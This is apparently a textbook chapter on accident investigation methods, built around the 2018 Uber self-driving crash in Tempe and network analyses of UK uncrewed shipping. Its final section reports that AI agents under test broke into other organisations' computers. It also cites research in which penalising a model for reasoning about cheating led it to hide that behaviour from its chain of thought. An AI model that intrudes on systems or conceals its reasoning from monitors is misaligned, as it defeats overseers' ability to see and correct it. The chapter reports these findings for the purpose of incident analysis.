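On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car belonged to Uber's automated driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency. The crash has an unusually full public record, and one group of researchers analysed it with eight methods, so it is useful for comparing what each method shows about the people who influenced the outcome.

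### What the car detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software then reclassified her repeatedly.

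| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
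| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for that type of object. For example, it would normally predict that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, but it assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions, so it never combined its several seconds of measurements of something crossing the road.

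The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. The system reported no sensor failures during the trip. In STAMP terms, its process model was wrong even though nothing had broken, as with the train doors that opened too early.

### Why the car did not brake hard

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system did not alert the operator when this delay began.

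After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The one-second delay mattered less than it might seem. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second that passed. Without the delay, 1.2 seconds of braking within this limit would have reduced the car's speed by

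½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second,

or about 8 mph. The car was already slowing slightly for a turn, so it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph. The four seconds that the software had already lost through its wrong predictions were much more important. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and quadrupled the limit. The company's simulation of the updated software, which also kept an object's previous positions, had the car braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoiding the crash.

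The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not choose between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

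Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Even so, after the crash Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's command would take priority. The two systems could evidently have run at the same time if the companies had done this work earlier.

### The operator and her phone

Records from the streaming service showed that a television programme was playing on Vasquez's account throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

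Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes.

Four days after the crash, police officers tested how far away an operator could have seen Herzberg. One officer stood near the crossing point at night, in dark clothes and with a bicycle, while another drove the car towards the spot. The driver could see the standing officer from 637 feet. The driver's task was easier than Vasquez's, because the driver was going 5 mph and knew what to look for. But the road was straight enough to give Vasquez a clear view for the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and Uber required operators to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid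 Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

The investigators also described Vasquez's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a system they have come to trust. She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. Bainbridge would have expected her attention to weaken, but that does not explain why a television programme was already playing when she reached the public road.

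### What Uber knew about its operators

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road from the driver's seat and the other to record events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with the tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. A colleague in the passenger seat might also have objected to the operator's phone use.

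This change is better evidence of the drift Rasmussen described than anything in the Watchkeeper crash, because its date is known and it was made for efficiency, though it is still only one step.

A camera in each car filmed the operator, but managers seldom watched the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

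The testing group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations had that duty in addition to others.

### What the regulators required

Arizona asked very little of companies that tested automated cars. Under an executive order from 2015, somebody inside or outside the car had to be able to direct its movement if necessary, but the company did not have to apply for permission. On 1 March 2018, the governor issued a new order that required companies testing empty cars to confirm in writing that their vehicles met certain conditions. Companies that kept a person in the car, as Uber did, only had to obey existing laws and regulations and did not have to submit anything.

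The state required less of Uber because Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber's software also relied on her as the main protection during the one-second delay. Similarly, several apparently separate safeguards on the Boeing 737 MAX all depended on the crew responding correctly.

At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had published guidance on automated vehicles. The agency invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment but did not require one, and it did not approve the ones it received.

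### One probable cause and several contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed the following as contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture;
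- Herzberg's crossing of the road away from a marked crossing while impaired by drugs;
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

Neither NHTSA nor the city of Tempe is on the list. The report's findings criticise NHTSA's self-assessment process and the lack of federal standards. The city had built a brick path across the central reservation that looked like a route to the road, although it had put up signs telling people not to cross there. The city replaced the path with rocks after the crash.

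The counterfactual test does not support taking this ranking to mean that Vasquez contributed more than anyone else. An attentive operator, better software or Volvo's own braking would each probably have prevented the death. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the failure of each safeguard therefore has a degree of responsibility of about 1, and two of the three failures were Uber's. Singling out the operator makes more sense as a judgement about roles, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had a duty to make sure operators did that job, and the investigators found that its safety culture had contributed to her distraction.

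The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Its six recommendations went to NHTSA, Arizona, Uber and an association of state vehicle administrators, and none concerned the conduct of individual operators. The agency evidently expected to prevent more crashes by changing the factors it had called contributing than by addressing the probable cause directly. Someone who read only the sentence on probable cause would get a very different idea of what needed to change, as newspaper readers did after Three Mile Island.

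### Eight methods compared

In 2018 the British government gave the RAC Foundation, a transport research charity, £480,000 to lead a trial of new ways to investigate road collisions. The foundation asked Neville Stanton, an engineer and psychologist at the University of Southampton, which method investigators should use. Stanton's *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019) uses the Tempe crash to compare eight methods. An academic version with the same title, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, gives more detail on the results.

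Besides AcciMap and CAST, the methods were:

- fault tree analysis, which works backwards from the accident through the combinations of conditions that produced it;
- Bow-Tie, which places threats and defences on one side of a hazardous event, and its consequences on the other;
- STEP, a timeline with a row for each person or object involved;
- FRAM, which examines how ordinary variations in several activities can combine to cause an accident;
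- EAST-BL, which maps networks of tasks, people and information and looks for failures in them;
- HFACS, which sorts human and organisational failures into set categories.

The researchers used four groups of criteria. The first was how many of six levels, from equipment up to government, each method covers. The second was how many of seven principles of accident causation it can represent, such as interactions between factors and migration from safe to unsafe practice. The third was methodological, including evidence of reliability and validity, and the fourth was practical. The table gives the main results.

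| Method | Levels covered, out of 6 | Principles covered, out of 7 | Evidence of reliability and validity | Ease of use | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 6 | 6 | Medium | High | Low |
| CAST | 6 | 5 | No rating | Low | High |
| EAST-BL | 5 | 5 | No rating | Medium | Medium |
| HFACS | 4 | 5 | Medium | High | Medium |
| Fault tree | 4 | 5 | High | Medium | Medium |
| STEP | 4 | 5 | No rating | High | Medium |
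| FRAM | 4 | 3 | No rating | Low | High |
| Bow-Tie | 3 | 4 | No rating | Medium | Medium |

The researchers recommended AcciMap because it did best overall. It covered every principle except the migration from safe to unsafe practice, which a static diagram cannot easily represent. They also recommended drawing an actor map first, so that the analyst lists everyone who may have had an influence before asking what each of them did or failed to do.

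Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that AcciMap had an advantage on the second group of criteria because Rasmussen developed both the principles and the method. Three of the researchers, Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, rated the methods using their own expertise and their experience of applying them to this crash. Stanton had helped to create EAST-BL but did not favour it.

The result also depends on how much weight each criterion receives. AcciMap's six practical ratings match STEP's, except that AcciMap takes less time. Stanton and colleagues call reliability and validity arguably the most important methodological criteria, and fault tree analysis scored highest on both. Someone investigating a mechanical failure might reasonably prefer it. But it normally covers only four levels, so it would be a poor choice for finding out whether Arizona's rules contributed to the crash.

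### What AcciMap, CAST and HFACS each found

The actor map of the crash has 19 entries. Thirteen are people or organisations, including Volvo, Uber's engineers, the governments of Arizona and California, and technical standards bodies. The other six are things, such as the bicycle and the road signs, which may have influenced the outcome but cannot be held accountable for it. The AcciMap then links 39 decisions, actions and events.

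The AcciMap goes further back than the NTSB's contributing factors. Uber had intended to test in California, but the state's regulators revoked its vehicle registrations in a dispute over permits. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state. An arrow on the map connects his decision to the economic growth that officials expected from automated vehicles. Stanton says only that this may have been the governor's reason, but the arrow does not show that uncertainty.

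The CAST analysis covers a similar range of organisations but comes closer to establishing accountability, because it identifies duties that each might have had. Volvo had allowed Uber to disable its braking, governments had no rules for assessing the risks of tests, and Uber's training and procedures did not stop operators from using phones. However, Stanton warns that CAST assumes a hierarchy, and the relationships between organisations do not always fit one. Volvo, for example, supplied the cars but did not supervise Uber.

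HFACS stands for Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for aviation from James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of defence line up. The analyst sorts failures into four levels, with these results for Tempe:

| HFACS level | Failures in the Tempe crash |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Herzberg did not use the marked crossing. The operator lost track of the road and allegedly broke the rule on phones |
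| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The brick path looked like a crossing, Uber had disabled Volvo's braking, the software misclassified Herzberg, she was intoxicated, and the operator had conflicting tasks |
| Unsafe supervision | Uber gave the operator too many tasks and did not identify risky behaviour in its plans |
| Organisational influences | Uber did not identify risky behaviour in the testing programme |

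The HFACS categories make it easy to count similar failures across many accidents. But the standard version has no level above the organisation, so it leaves out Arizona and NHTSA, although some analysts have added a government level. HFACS also lists the disabled braking under "technological environment". Engineers at two companies decided that the systems should not run together, and this category makes their decision look like a condition that the operator happened to work in.

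Carl Macrae, who studies organisations and risk, reanalysed the public investigation reports on the crash in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). He derived five sources of risk from them: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The epistemic category adds the most to the other methods because it covers what people knew and how they could have known more. Uber's unwatched recordings are a good example. Macrae built the framework from this one crash, so its fit with Tempe is not evidence that it would work elsewhere.

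### Who answered for the crash in court

In March 2019, the Yavapai County attorney, who had taken over the case from the county where the crash occurred, concluded that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family shortly after the crash.

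Of the 13 people and organisations on the actor map, only the operator faced criminal charges. This matches the NTSB's ranking, but the ranking cannot explain the decision not to charge Uber, because the prosecutor made it eight months before the agency adopted its report. The full public account of the unwatched recordings and the missing safety plan also came too late to inform that decision. Having it earlier might not have changed the outcome, because a contributory factor is not necessarily a crime.

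Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. She had more control than the 737 MAX crews, since she could have seen Herzberg and braked, and she broke a rule she knew about. The case fits Elish's term better in how the consequences were divided between her and Uber. Uber chose to put one person in the car, rely on that person in emergencies and rarely check what they were doing. It had to explain these choices to the NTSB, and Arizona suspended its testing, but no jury weighed Vasquez's conduct against the company's because she pleaded guilty.

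### Checking the analyses against the final report

Stanton and colleagues finished their work before the full investigation report came out, relying on a short preliminary report and news coverage. The final report therefore provides a rough test of their analyses.

| Question | Stanton and colleagues | NTSB's final report |
|---|---|---|
| Was the road lit? | No | Yes, by street lights |
| Why was Volvo's braking off? | To avoid an erratic ride caused by false alarms | To avoid radar interference and conflicting brake commands |
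| Why did the car not brake hard? | The software called for emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it | Uber's software delayed braking and then judged that it could no longer prevent the crash |
| How many operators were there? | One, on an eight-hour shift | One, because Uber had removed the second about five months earlier |
| Did managers check on operators? | Not covered | Rarely, although they had recordings |

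Some of these differences affect the recommendations. The researchers suggested better street lighting, but lighting was not a problem on this part of the road. They also suggested leaving the car's built-in safety systems on. That was good advice in principle, but switching them on without first changing the radars might have made both systems less reliable.

The CAST analysis concluded that the failures were mainly ones of control, with feedback less important. That conclusion is hard to maintain now, because feedback failed in two ways. Managers did not look at the recordings that would have shown them what operators were doing, and the operator got no warning during the one second in which the software was waiting for her to act.

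Stanton expected the facts to change but thought this unlikely to affect the comparison of methods. He was probably right about qualities such as ease of use. The errors still matter to anyone who reads an AcciMap as an account of an accident, because its boxes and arrows look equally reliable whether they rest on recorded data or a newspaper article.

Official reports also depend on their sources. Uber supplied the NTSB with most of the data on what its software had detected. Investigators could check the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders, but those recorders held no data on how Uber's software had classified Herzberg. Uber also failed to test Vasquez for drugs after the crash, although its policy required it, so investigators had to rely on a police officer trained to recognise impairment, who had examined her at the scene.

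### Separating hindsight from what people knew

As in any CAST analysis, the way to avoid hindsight bias is to ask what people knew at the time, in this case before 18 March 2018.

The software's failure to allow for pedestrians away from crossings looks bad even by this standard. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber's own training course simulated them with motorised dummies, so some people at Uber clearly knew about them. The company also knew that operators used their phones, because it had already caught 18 operators doing so.

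The exact way the software failed would have been harder to predict. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In 37 earlier crashes and incidents across the company's test fleet, other vehicles had usually hit the test car, and no test car had struck a pedestrian. A manager who looked only at these records could have believed the cars were safe enough. That belief would explain some of Uber's decisions, but it would not excuse the company for giving no one the job of questioning it.

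### Whether different analysts would agree

A method is reliable if different analysts, or the same analyst on another day, get similar results from the same evidence. It is valid if those results identify the real influences on the accident.

Suppose two analysts each list 30 contributory factors for the Tempe crash, and 20 match. Together they have named 40 factors and agree on half. To test validity, someone could compare one analyst's list with a fuller investigation. If that investigation supports 24 of the 30 factors and finds 12 that the analyst missed, the analyst has identified 24 out of 36, or two-thirds, and has included six without good support.

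Analysts can agree with each other and still be wrong. For example, two analysts who read the same news story might both wrongly record that the street was unlit.

Stanton and colleagues found little or no information on the reliability or validity of most of the methods. Their own study could not provide it because the same team carried out all eight analyses. A proper reliability test would have several analysts work separately from the same file. In 2019, Gonçalves Filho and colleagues instead compared four separately published studies of one accident. Such comparisons are harder to interpret because each team chooses its own sources, so differences may come from the evidence as well as the method.

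Analysts using AcciMap are particularly likely to disagree because it has no built-in list of factors. Set categories such as those in HFACS should make agreement easier, but analysts must still use judgement. One might classify Vasquez's phone use as a routine violation because Uber had caught other operators doing the same, while another might call it exceptional because she had a clean record. The choice matters because "routine" suggests that management tolerated the practice.

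Supporters of AcciMap accept much of this criticism. Stanton proposed a standard classification of actors and factors, a matrix to guide analysts when they link events, and a training course accompanied by studies of reliability and validity. Researchers have already developed classifications for outdoor activities and heavy goods vehicle crashes, though these would need adapting for cars. A standard list should make results more consistent, but it may lead analysts to overlook influences that are not on it. For example, a list drawn up before 2018 might well have omitted Uber's decision to discard an object's previous positions.

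Cost also limits how widely investigators can use these methods. About 1,700 people die on British roads each year, and Stanton and colleagues say that current funding could not support an actor map and AcciMap for every death. They propose concentrating on collisions that kill several people and on recurring types of collision, then combining the results to find the most common influences. This would work only if investigators collected more evidence about companies and regulators, because most existing data concern the driver, the vehicle and the road.

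## Finding who has influence before an accident

An analyst can also draw an actor map before anything goes wrong, and look for people who should be in contact but are not. Such a gap contributed to the loss of the *Sewol*, a South Korean ferry that capsized in 2014, killing more than 300 people. One organisation knew the ferry's weight limit and another knew how much weight it carried, but the two did not communicate and nobody enforced the limit. Lynch, Banks and colleagues (2023), in *The application of a system-based risk management framework and social network analysis*, cite this case from earlier AcciMap studies. They look for weak points in the system around uncrewed ships in the UK using social network analysis, a set of methods for measuring the connections between people or organisations.

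### How an actor map becomes a network

In the network, each actor is a node. Each line of instruction, supply or reporting is a directed link, an arrow from the giver to the receiver. Two actors who influence each other have two links, one in each direction.

Density is the number of links present divided by the number possible. Each of n actors could have a link to n − 1 others, so

density = links present / n(n − 1).

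Sociometric status measures how busy one actor is compared with the others:

status = (links out + links in) / (n − 1).

It ranges from 0, for an actor with no links, to 2, for one with links to and from everybody else.

Suppose a company runs uncrewed survey boats. The manufacturer supplies boats to the company and technical information to a trainer. The company instructs the operator, the trainer teaches the operator, and the operator reports to the company. A regulator has no contact with any of them yet. Five actors could have 20 one-way links and these have five, so the density is 5/20 = 0.25. The regulator's status is 0 because it has no links.

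A new law then lets the regulator set rules for the manufacturer and the company, and requires the company to report incidents to the regulator. These changes raise the density to 8/20 = 0.40 and the regulator's status to 3/4 = 0.75.

| Actor | Status before the law | Status after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Company | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Trainer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Operator | 0.75 | 0.75 |
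| Regulator | 0 | 0.75 |

The company now has the highest status because the law gave it another body to obey and report to. Status counts links in both directions, so a high value can mean an actor influences many others, depends on many others, or both.

Density also needs to be interpreted carefully because it depends on how many actors the analyst includes. Adding a sixth actor with no links would lower the density of the second network from 0.40 to 0.27, although none of the original five would be supervised any less.

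### Automated cars and uncrewed ships in the UK

In *Who is responsible for automated driving?*, Banks, Stanton and Plant (2019) applied network metrics to a map of the actors in UK automated driving, arranged by the levels of Rasmussen's framework. They observed that vehicle manufacturers had largely been left to design automated features on their own initiative. According to Lynch and colleagues, who took their metrics from this study, industry actors had high status and central positions, while regulators had little influence. No national committee stood out, and drivers and others at the lower levels lacked guidance. Five years before the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Banks and colleagues recommended changes at each level that would shift influence from manufacturers to governing bodies.

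The study of ships covers uncrewed vessels with an operator in a control centre elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues identified actors from earlier maps, government documents, organisations' websites and the industry's voluntary code of practice. They added international and national committees to Rasmussen's six levels. They drew two links between the International Maritime Organisation (IMO) and the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for example, because the agency enforces the IMO's rules in the UK and represents the country at the IMO.

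Three experts reviewed the network in turn. The second, who had worked mainly in defence, added one actor and 27 links and removed one link. The third, who knew the regulators and committees best, added 14 actors and 92 links and removed six. The final network had 60 actors and 298 links. Nearly a third of those links came from the last expert consulted, so a fourth might well have changed the network again.

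The density was 298/(60 × 59) = 0.084. The formula printed in the paper would give twice this value, but the reported results match the definition above. Lynch and colleagues describe such a network as loosely coupled, meaning its actors work fairly independently.

They called an actor "key" if its status was at least one standard deviation above the average, which put the threshold at 0.28. Seven actors reached it. The table lists these seven and the two regulators, first in the network as it stood and then in an imagined future network with regulations written for uncrewed ships.

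| Actor | Links out and in, at the time | Status | Links out and in, future | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 18 and 15 | 0.56 | 18 and 16 | 0.56 |
| Research and development centres | 18 and 12 | 0.51 | 18 and 14 | 0.52 |
| Technology companies | 13 and 12 | 0.42 | 13 and 14 | 0.44 |
| The ships themselves | 4 and 21 | 0.42 | 4 and 22 | 0.43 |
| Operators | 8 and 11 | 0.32 | 8 and 13 | 0.34 |
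| Department for Transport | 10 and 9 | 0.32 | 10 and 9 | 0.31 |
| Working group that wrote the industry code | 4 and 15 | 0.32 | 4 and 15 | 0.31 |
| Maritime and Coastguard Agency | 7 and 8 | 0.25 | 28 and 12 | 0.66 |
| Defence Maritime Regulator | 7 and 3 | 0.17 | 17 and 4 | 0.34 |

Lynch and colleagues concluded that industry had the most influence and that the regulators needed more. This agrees with the study of cars, but Victoria Banks and Katherine Plant worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Thales UK again part-funded the work and employed three of the six authors.

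The way the researchers grouped the actors probably exaggerates the difference. "Manufacturers" is a single node that combines the links of many firms, whereas the Maritime and Coastguard Agency is one organisation. If each manufacturer had its own node, most would probably have fewer than 33 links.

The result also depends on the metric. The agency had too few links to be a key actor by status, but it had the second-highest centrality in the network, a measure of how short the routes are between an actor and all the others. It also scored well on betweenness, which counts how often an actor lies on the shortest route between two others. This made the agency well placed to pass on information, even though it had direct contact with few of the people who built or operated the ships.

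### What regulation would change

The researchers created the future network by adding two actors and 54 links. Most of the links ran from the two regulators to industry, to the providers of training and other resources, and to the equipment. Others ran from professional institutions to training centres, and from there to managers and operators. The network's density rose to 352/(62 × 61) = 0.093, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency became the busiest actor.

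The regulator's status was bound to rise, because the researchers themselves drew 21 new links from it to other actors, and those links raise its status whether or not anyone obeys the rules. Lynch and colleagues concluded that regulation would make the system more resilient, but they did not test how either network would cope with a failure. The future network is more useful as a list of links to check. For example, somebody could check whether the regulator has any say in what a training centre teaches.

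The future network may have a weakness, because the two regulators together gain 31 outgoing links but only five incoming ones. In Leveson's terms, the network adds many commands and very little feedback. A regulator in this position could issue rules for training centres and equipment without finding out whether they worked. Feedback to the regulator also failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. The researchers may have assumed that reports would follow once rules existed, but the network does not include those reports.

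The operators also gain two incoming links and no outgoing ones. They would receive more training and guidance but have no new way to tell anyone if the guidance was wrong.

The Department for Transport and the working group are no longer key actors in the future network, although each keeps all 19 of its links, because the average rose and the threshold went up to 0.32. An official who saw only the lists of key actors might wrongly conclude that regulation had weakened the department.

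### The international code for autonomous ships

When Lynch and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody expected international regulations for these ships before 2028. In May 2026, IMO adopted a voluntary code, which took effect on 1 July. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments will first gain experience with this version. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. The link from IMO to national regulators now exists, but for now a government may ignore the code because it is voluntary.

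IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) applies to cargo ships, and the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) gives the lower limit as 500 gross tonnage, though the code invites governments to apply it to smaller ships where practicable. The size limit restricts how much the code changes the UK network, because Lynch and colleagues drew on an industry code for vessels of up to 24 metres, which are usually far below 500 gross tonnage. The international code also excludes warships, so it creates none of the ten new outgoing links that the defence regulator has in the future network.

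For the ships it covers, the code supplies several of the missing connections. The government authority or a body it recognises should issue a safety certificate for the ship, and give a remote operations centre a separate certificate for each ship the centre operates. The company should document how it divides tasks between itself, the centre and the ship. If the authority has approved a centre's operators to control one ship, it may have to review that approval before they take on a second. The approval process would catch a change like Uber's decision to give one person the work of two, if the company reported it.

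The code also provides for feedback, which the future network mostly lacks. Under the code, surveyors should inspect the ship and the centre every year, and the checks on the ship include its operating records.

IMO's review of its older rules left unclear who counted as the master of a ship with nobody on board. gCaptain, a shipping news site, lists this among the main unresolved issues, along with remote operators' responsibilities and liability for decisions made by software. IMO explains that under the new code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* adds that the master should be on board whenever crew or other people are.

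The code defines a remote operator as a qualified person who operates some or all of a ship's functions from a remote centre. This could be the master or somebody else. In the UK, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators* sets out separate responsibilities for the owner or operating company, and uses "remote operator" for anyone with suitable experience who takes part in remote operation, including the master. An analyst who draws a single node for "operators" could therefore be combining the person with overall responsibility and a colleague who watches the engine readings.

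Some of the links concerning training now exist in the UK as well. In June 2025 the Maritime and Coastguard Agency published a pilot scheme, *MCA Remote Operator Training and Certification* (2025), under which it audits training providers before approving them. Senior remote operators must hold one of several existing certificates, such as those for senior officers on conventional ships. These certificates may not be enough, since research cited by Lynch and colleagues found gaps in seafarers' training, including in how to diagnose faults in automated systems.

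A master who is named as having overall responsibility still does not control everything that can go wrong. A master ashore may work in a centre run by one company and rely on navigation software written by another. In *Accountability in an autonomous era* (Andrews, 2024), Ross Macfarlane of MASSPeople, a body that works on training standards, suggested appointing an accountable manager, as airlines do, who would answer to regulators for any incident. He also pointed out that a ship might have to pass from one country's centre to another's during a voyage, with responsibility transferred each time. A network of links would not record when each transfer happened, or what each centre was supposed to do beforehand.

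### Recording who has which duty

In responsibility modelling, an analyst draws a diagram of the people, organisations and machines involved, the responsibilities assigned to each, and the resources they need to meet them. *Responsibility Modelling for the Sociotechnical Risk Analysis of Coalitions of Systems* (Greenwood and Sommerville, 2011) defines a responsibility as a duty to achieve, maintain or avoid some state while respecting organisational, social and cultural norms. The last condition makes a duty different from a goal. A doctor who treats a patient by the accepted standards may have met the duty even if the patient dies.

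They applied the method to what they call a coalition of systems, in which independent organisations cooperate only because their interests happen to overlap. An IT company with about 30 employees collected data from a client's oil and gas assets in the North Sea, using servers in its own data centre. The company was considering moving the service to Amazon's cloud. The researchers interviewed six employees and drew separate models of the existing and proposed arrangements.

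For each point where the company would depend on an outside organisation, they then asked what would happen if something went wrong. A list of keywords prompted them to consider whether a resource or an action might come early, late or never, be insufficient or impaired, or change permanently, and whether someone might try and fail to provide it. For example, applying "insufficient" to Amazon's documentation suggested that support staff might not be able to resolve a client's problem in time, which could put the company in breach of its contract. The researchers recommended checking the documentation and running a pilot before the move.

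They found 14 risks. The most relevant to accountability concerned the support manager, whose job was to resolve clients' problems promptly. After the move, this would depend on Amazon's support staff and the client's internet provider, neither of whom the manager could instruct. The manager would have the same duty but would lose much of the control over the outcome.

The researchers did not have permission to interview suppliers or clients, so the model contains only the company's view of what others were supposed to do. Such a model should reveal disagreements between organisations about their duties, but interviews at only one organisation will miss many of them.

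Ryan and colleagues extended the approach to systems that use machine learning. They record which kind of responsibility an actor has for each task, and who uses the results. Their keywords include "misassigned" (a task given to someone unsuited to it), "overloaded" (a person with too much to do), and "duplicated" (a task that two people perform, possibly in different ways).

Ryan and colleagues tried the method on the Tempe crash, beginning with a diagram of the tasks as assigned. They then marked the car's warning as late, and Uber's risk analysis and monitoring of drivers as insufficient. The arrows in the diagram show how poor risk assessment affected the driving system, which then gave its warning too late to help and left more of the risk with Vasquez. They acknowledge that they already knew the outcome of the crash, so they also modelled an unfinished system of their own, which predicts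 whether a patient with diabetes has a high or low risk of complications in the next six months. The developer can partly compensate for gaps in the public data used to train it, such as too few patients from some groups, but the doctor has to deal with any misleading predictions that remain.

### Comparing duty with influence

The support manager had too little influence to fulfil their duty. The opposite problem also arose at Tempe, where Uber's poor monitoring of its drivers' attentiveness contributed to the crash, but Ryan and colleagues identified no legal duty or safety standard that required such monitoring. A network drawn in 2017 would have given Uber a high status because it wrote the software, hired the drivers and dealt with the state, but it would not have shown that nobody was legally obliged to watch the recordings.

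Together, the two methods can find both problems. The analyst lists each duty, asks what its holder needs to know, and checks whether the network has a route for that information. The table shows this analysis for the company with the survey boats after the new law.

| Duty | Holder | What the holder needs to know | Route in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond when a boat fails | Operator | How the boats fail | From the manufacturer, through the company or the trainer |
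| Teach operators about failures | Trainer | What operators find difficult | From the operator, through the company, the regulator and the manufacturer |
| Correct faults in the design | Manufacturer | What goes wrong at sea | From the operator, through the company and the regulator |
| Stop the use of unsafe boats | Regulator | Which incidents have occurred | From the company |

The second duty has the worst route. An operator's complaint about the training would have to pass through three organisations to reach the trainer, and any of them might drop it. Before the law existed, the complaint could not have got further than the company. A direct link from the operator to the trainer would help a lot, although it would raise the network's density only from 0.40 to 0.45.

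Even a short route may be weak, because the network counts every link equally. In the study of ships, the Department for Transport, the working group and the operators each have 19 links, so they have the same status. But the department can propose laws, the working group can only recommend, and the operators mostly carry out others' decisions. IMO is not a key actor in either network, although UK regulators will have to enforce any binding rules it adopts. Lynch and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest giving more weight to links based on legislation.

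Weighting requires the analyst to decide how much stronger such a link is. If the regulator's two rules in the survey example count three times as much as any other link, the regulator's status rises from 0.75 to 7/4 = 1.75. The company's status also rises to 1.75 because it receives one of the rules, so having to obey a rule makes it look more influential. Counting incoming and outgoing links separately would avoid this, but the weight of three would still be arbitrary.

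To judge the quality of the information passed between people or organizations, an analyst would have to read some of the reports and find out what the recipients did with them. Counting the links in a network doesn't measure this. The FAA received fragments of information about MCAS through several channels, which would have looked like good oversight on a network diagram.

Legitimacy is harder to assess, because the same contact can be proper or improper. The working group that wrote the UK's industry code has 15 incoming links, and its members include manufacturers, technology companies, training centres and the regulator. Manufacturers have good reason to take part because they know things about their ships that officials do not, but they also benefit from rules that are cheap to follow. The network would look the same whether manufacturers had corrected a technical error or persuaded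 the group to drop an expensive safety test. To find out which had happened, an analyst would need the drafts of the code and a record of who had asked for each change.

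## When the machine learns or acts on its own

To judge a controller, an investigator must determine what it was meant to do and what information it acted on. Boeing's requirements and code recorded both for MCAS. A learned model learns its behaviour from data, so there may be no such record. An AI agent uses such a model to carry out tasks by itself, with tools such as a web browser. Researchers have started to adapt STAMP and related methods to these systems. They got real cases to study in the summer of 2026, when agents under test at several AI companies broke into other organisations' computers.

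### How learned models complicate the analysis

An engineer cannot look up a language model's process model as a stored value, the way one could look up the speed reading in the train-door software. The nearest evidence is often the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a task, but this text can be misleading. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. A chain of thought that shows no sign of cheating may therefore result from how the company trained the model.

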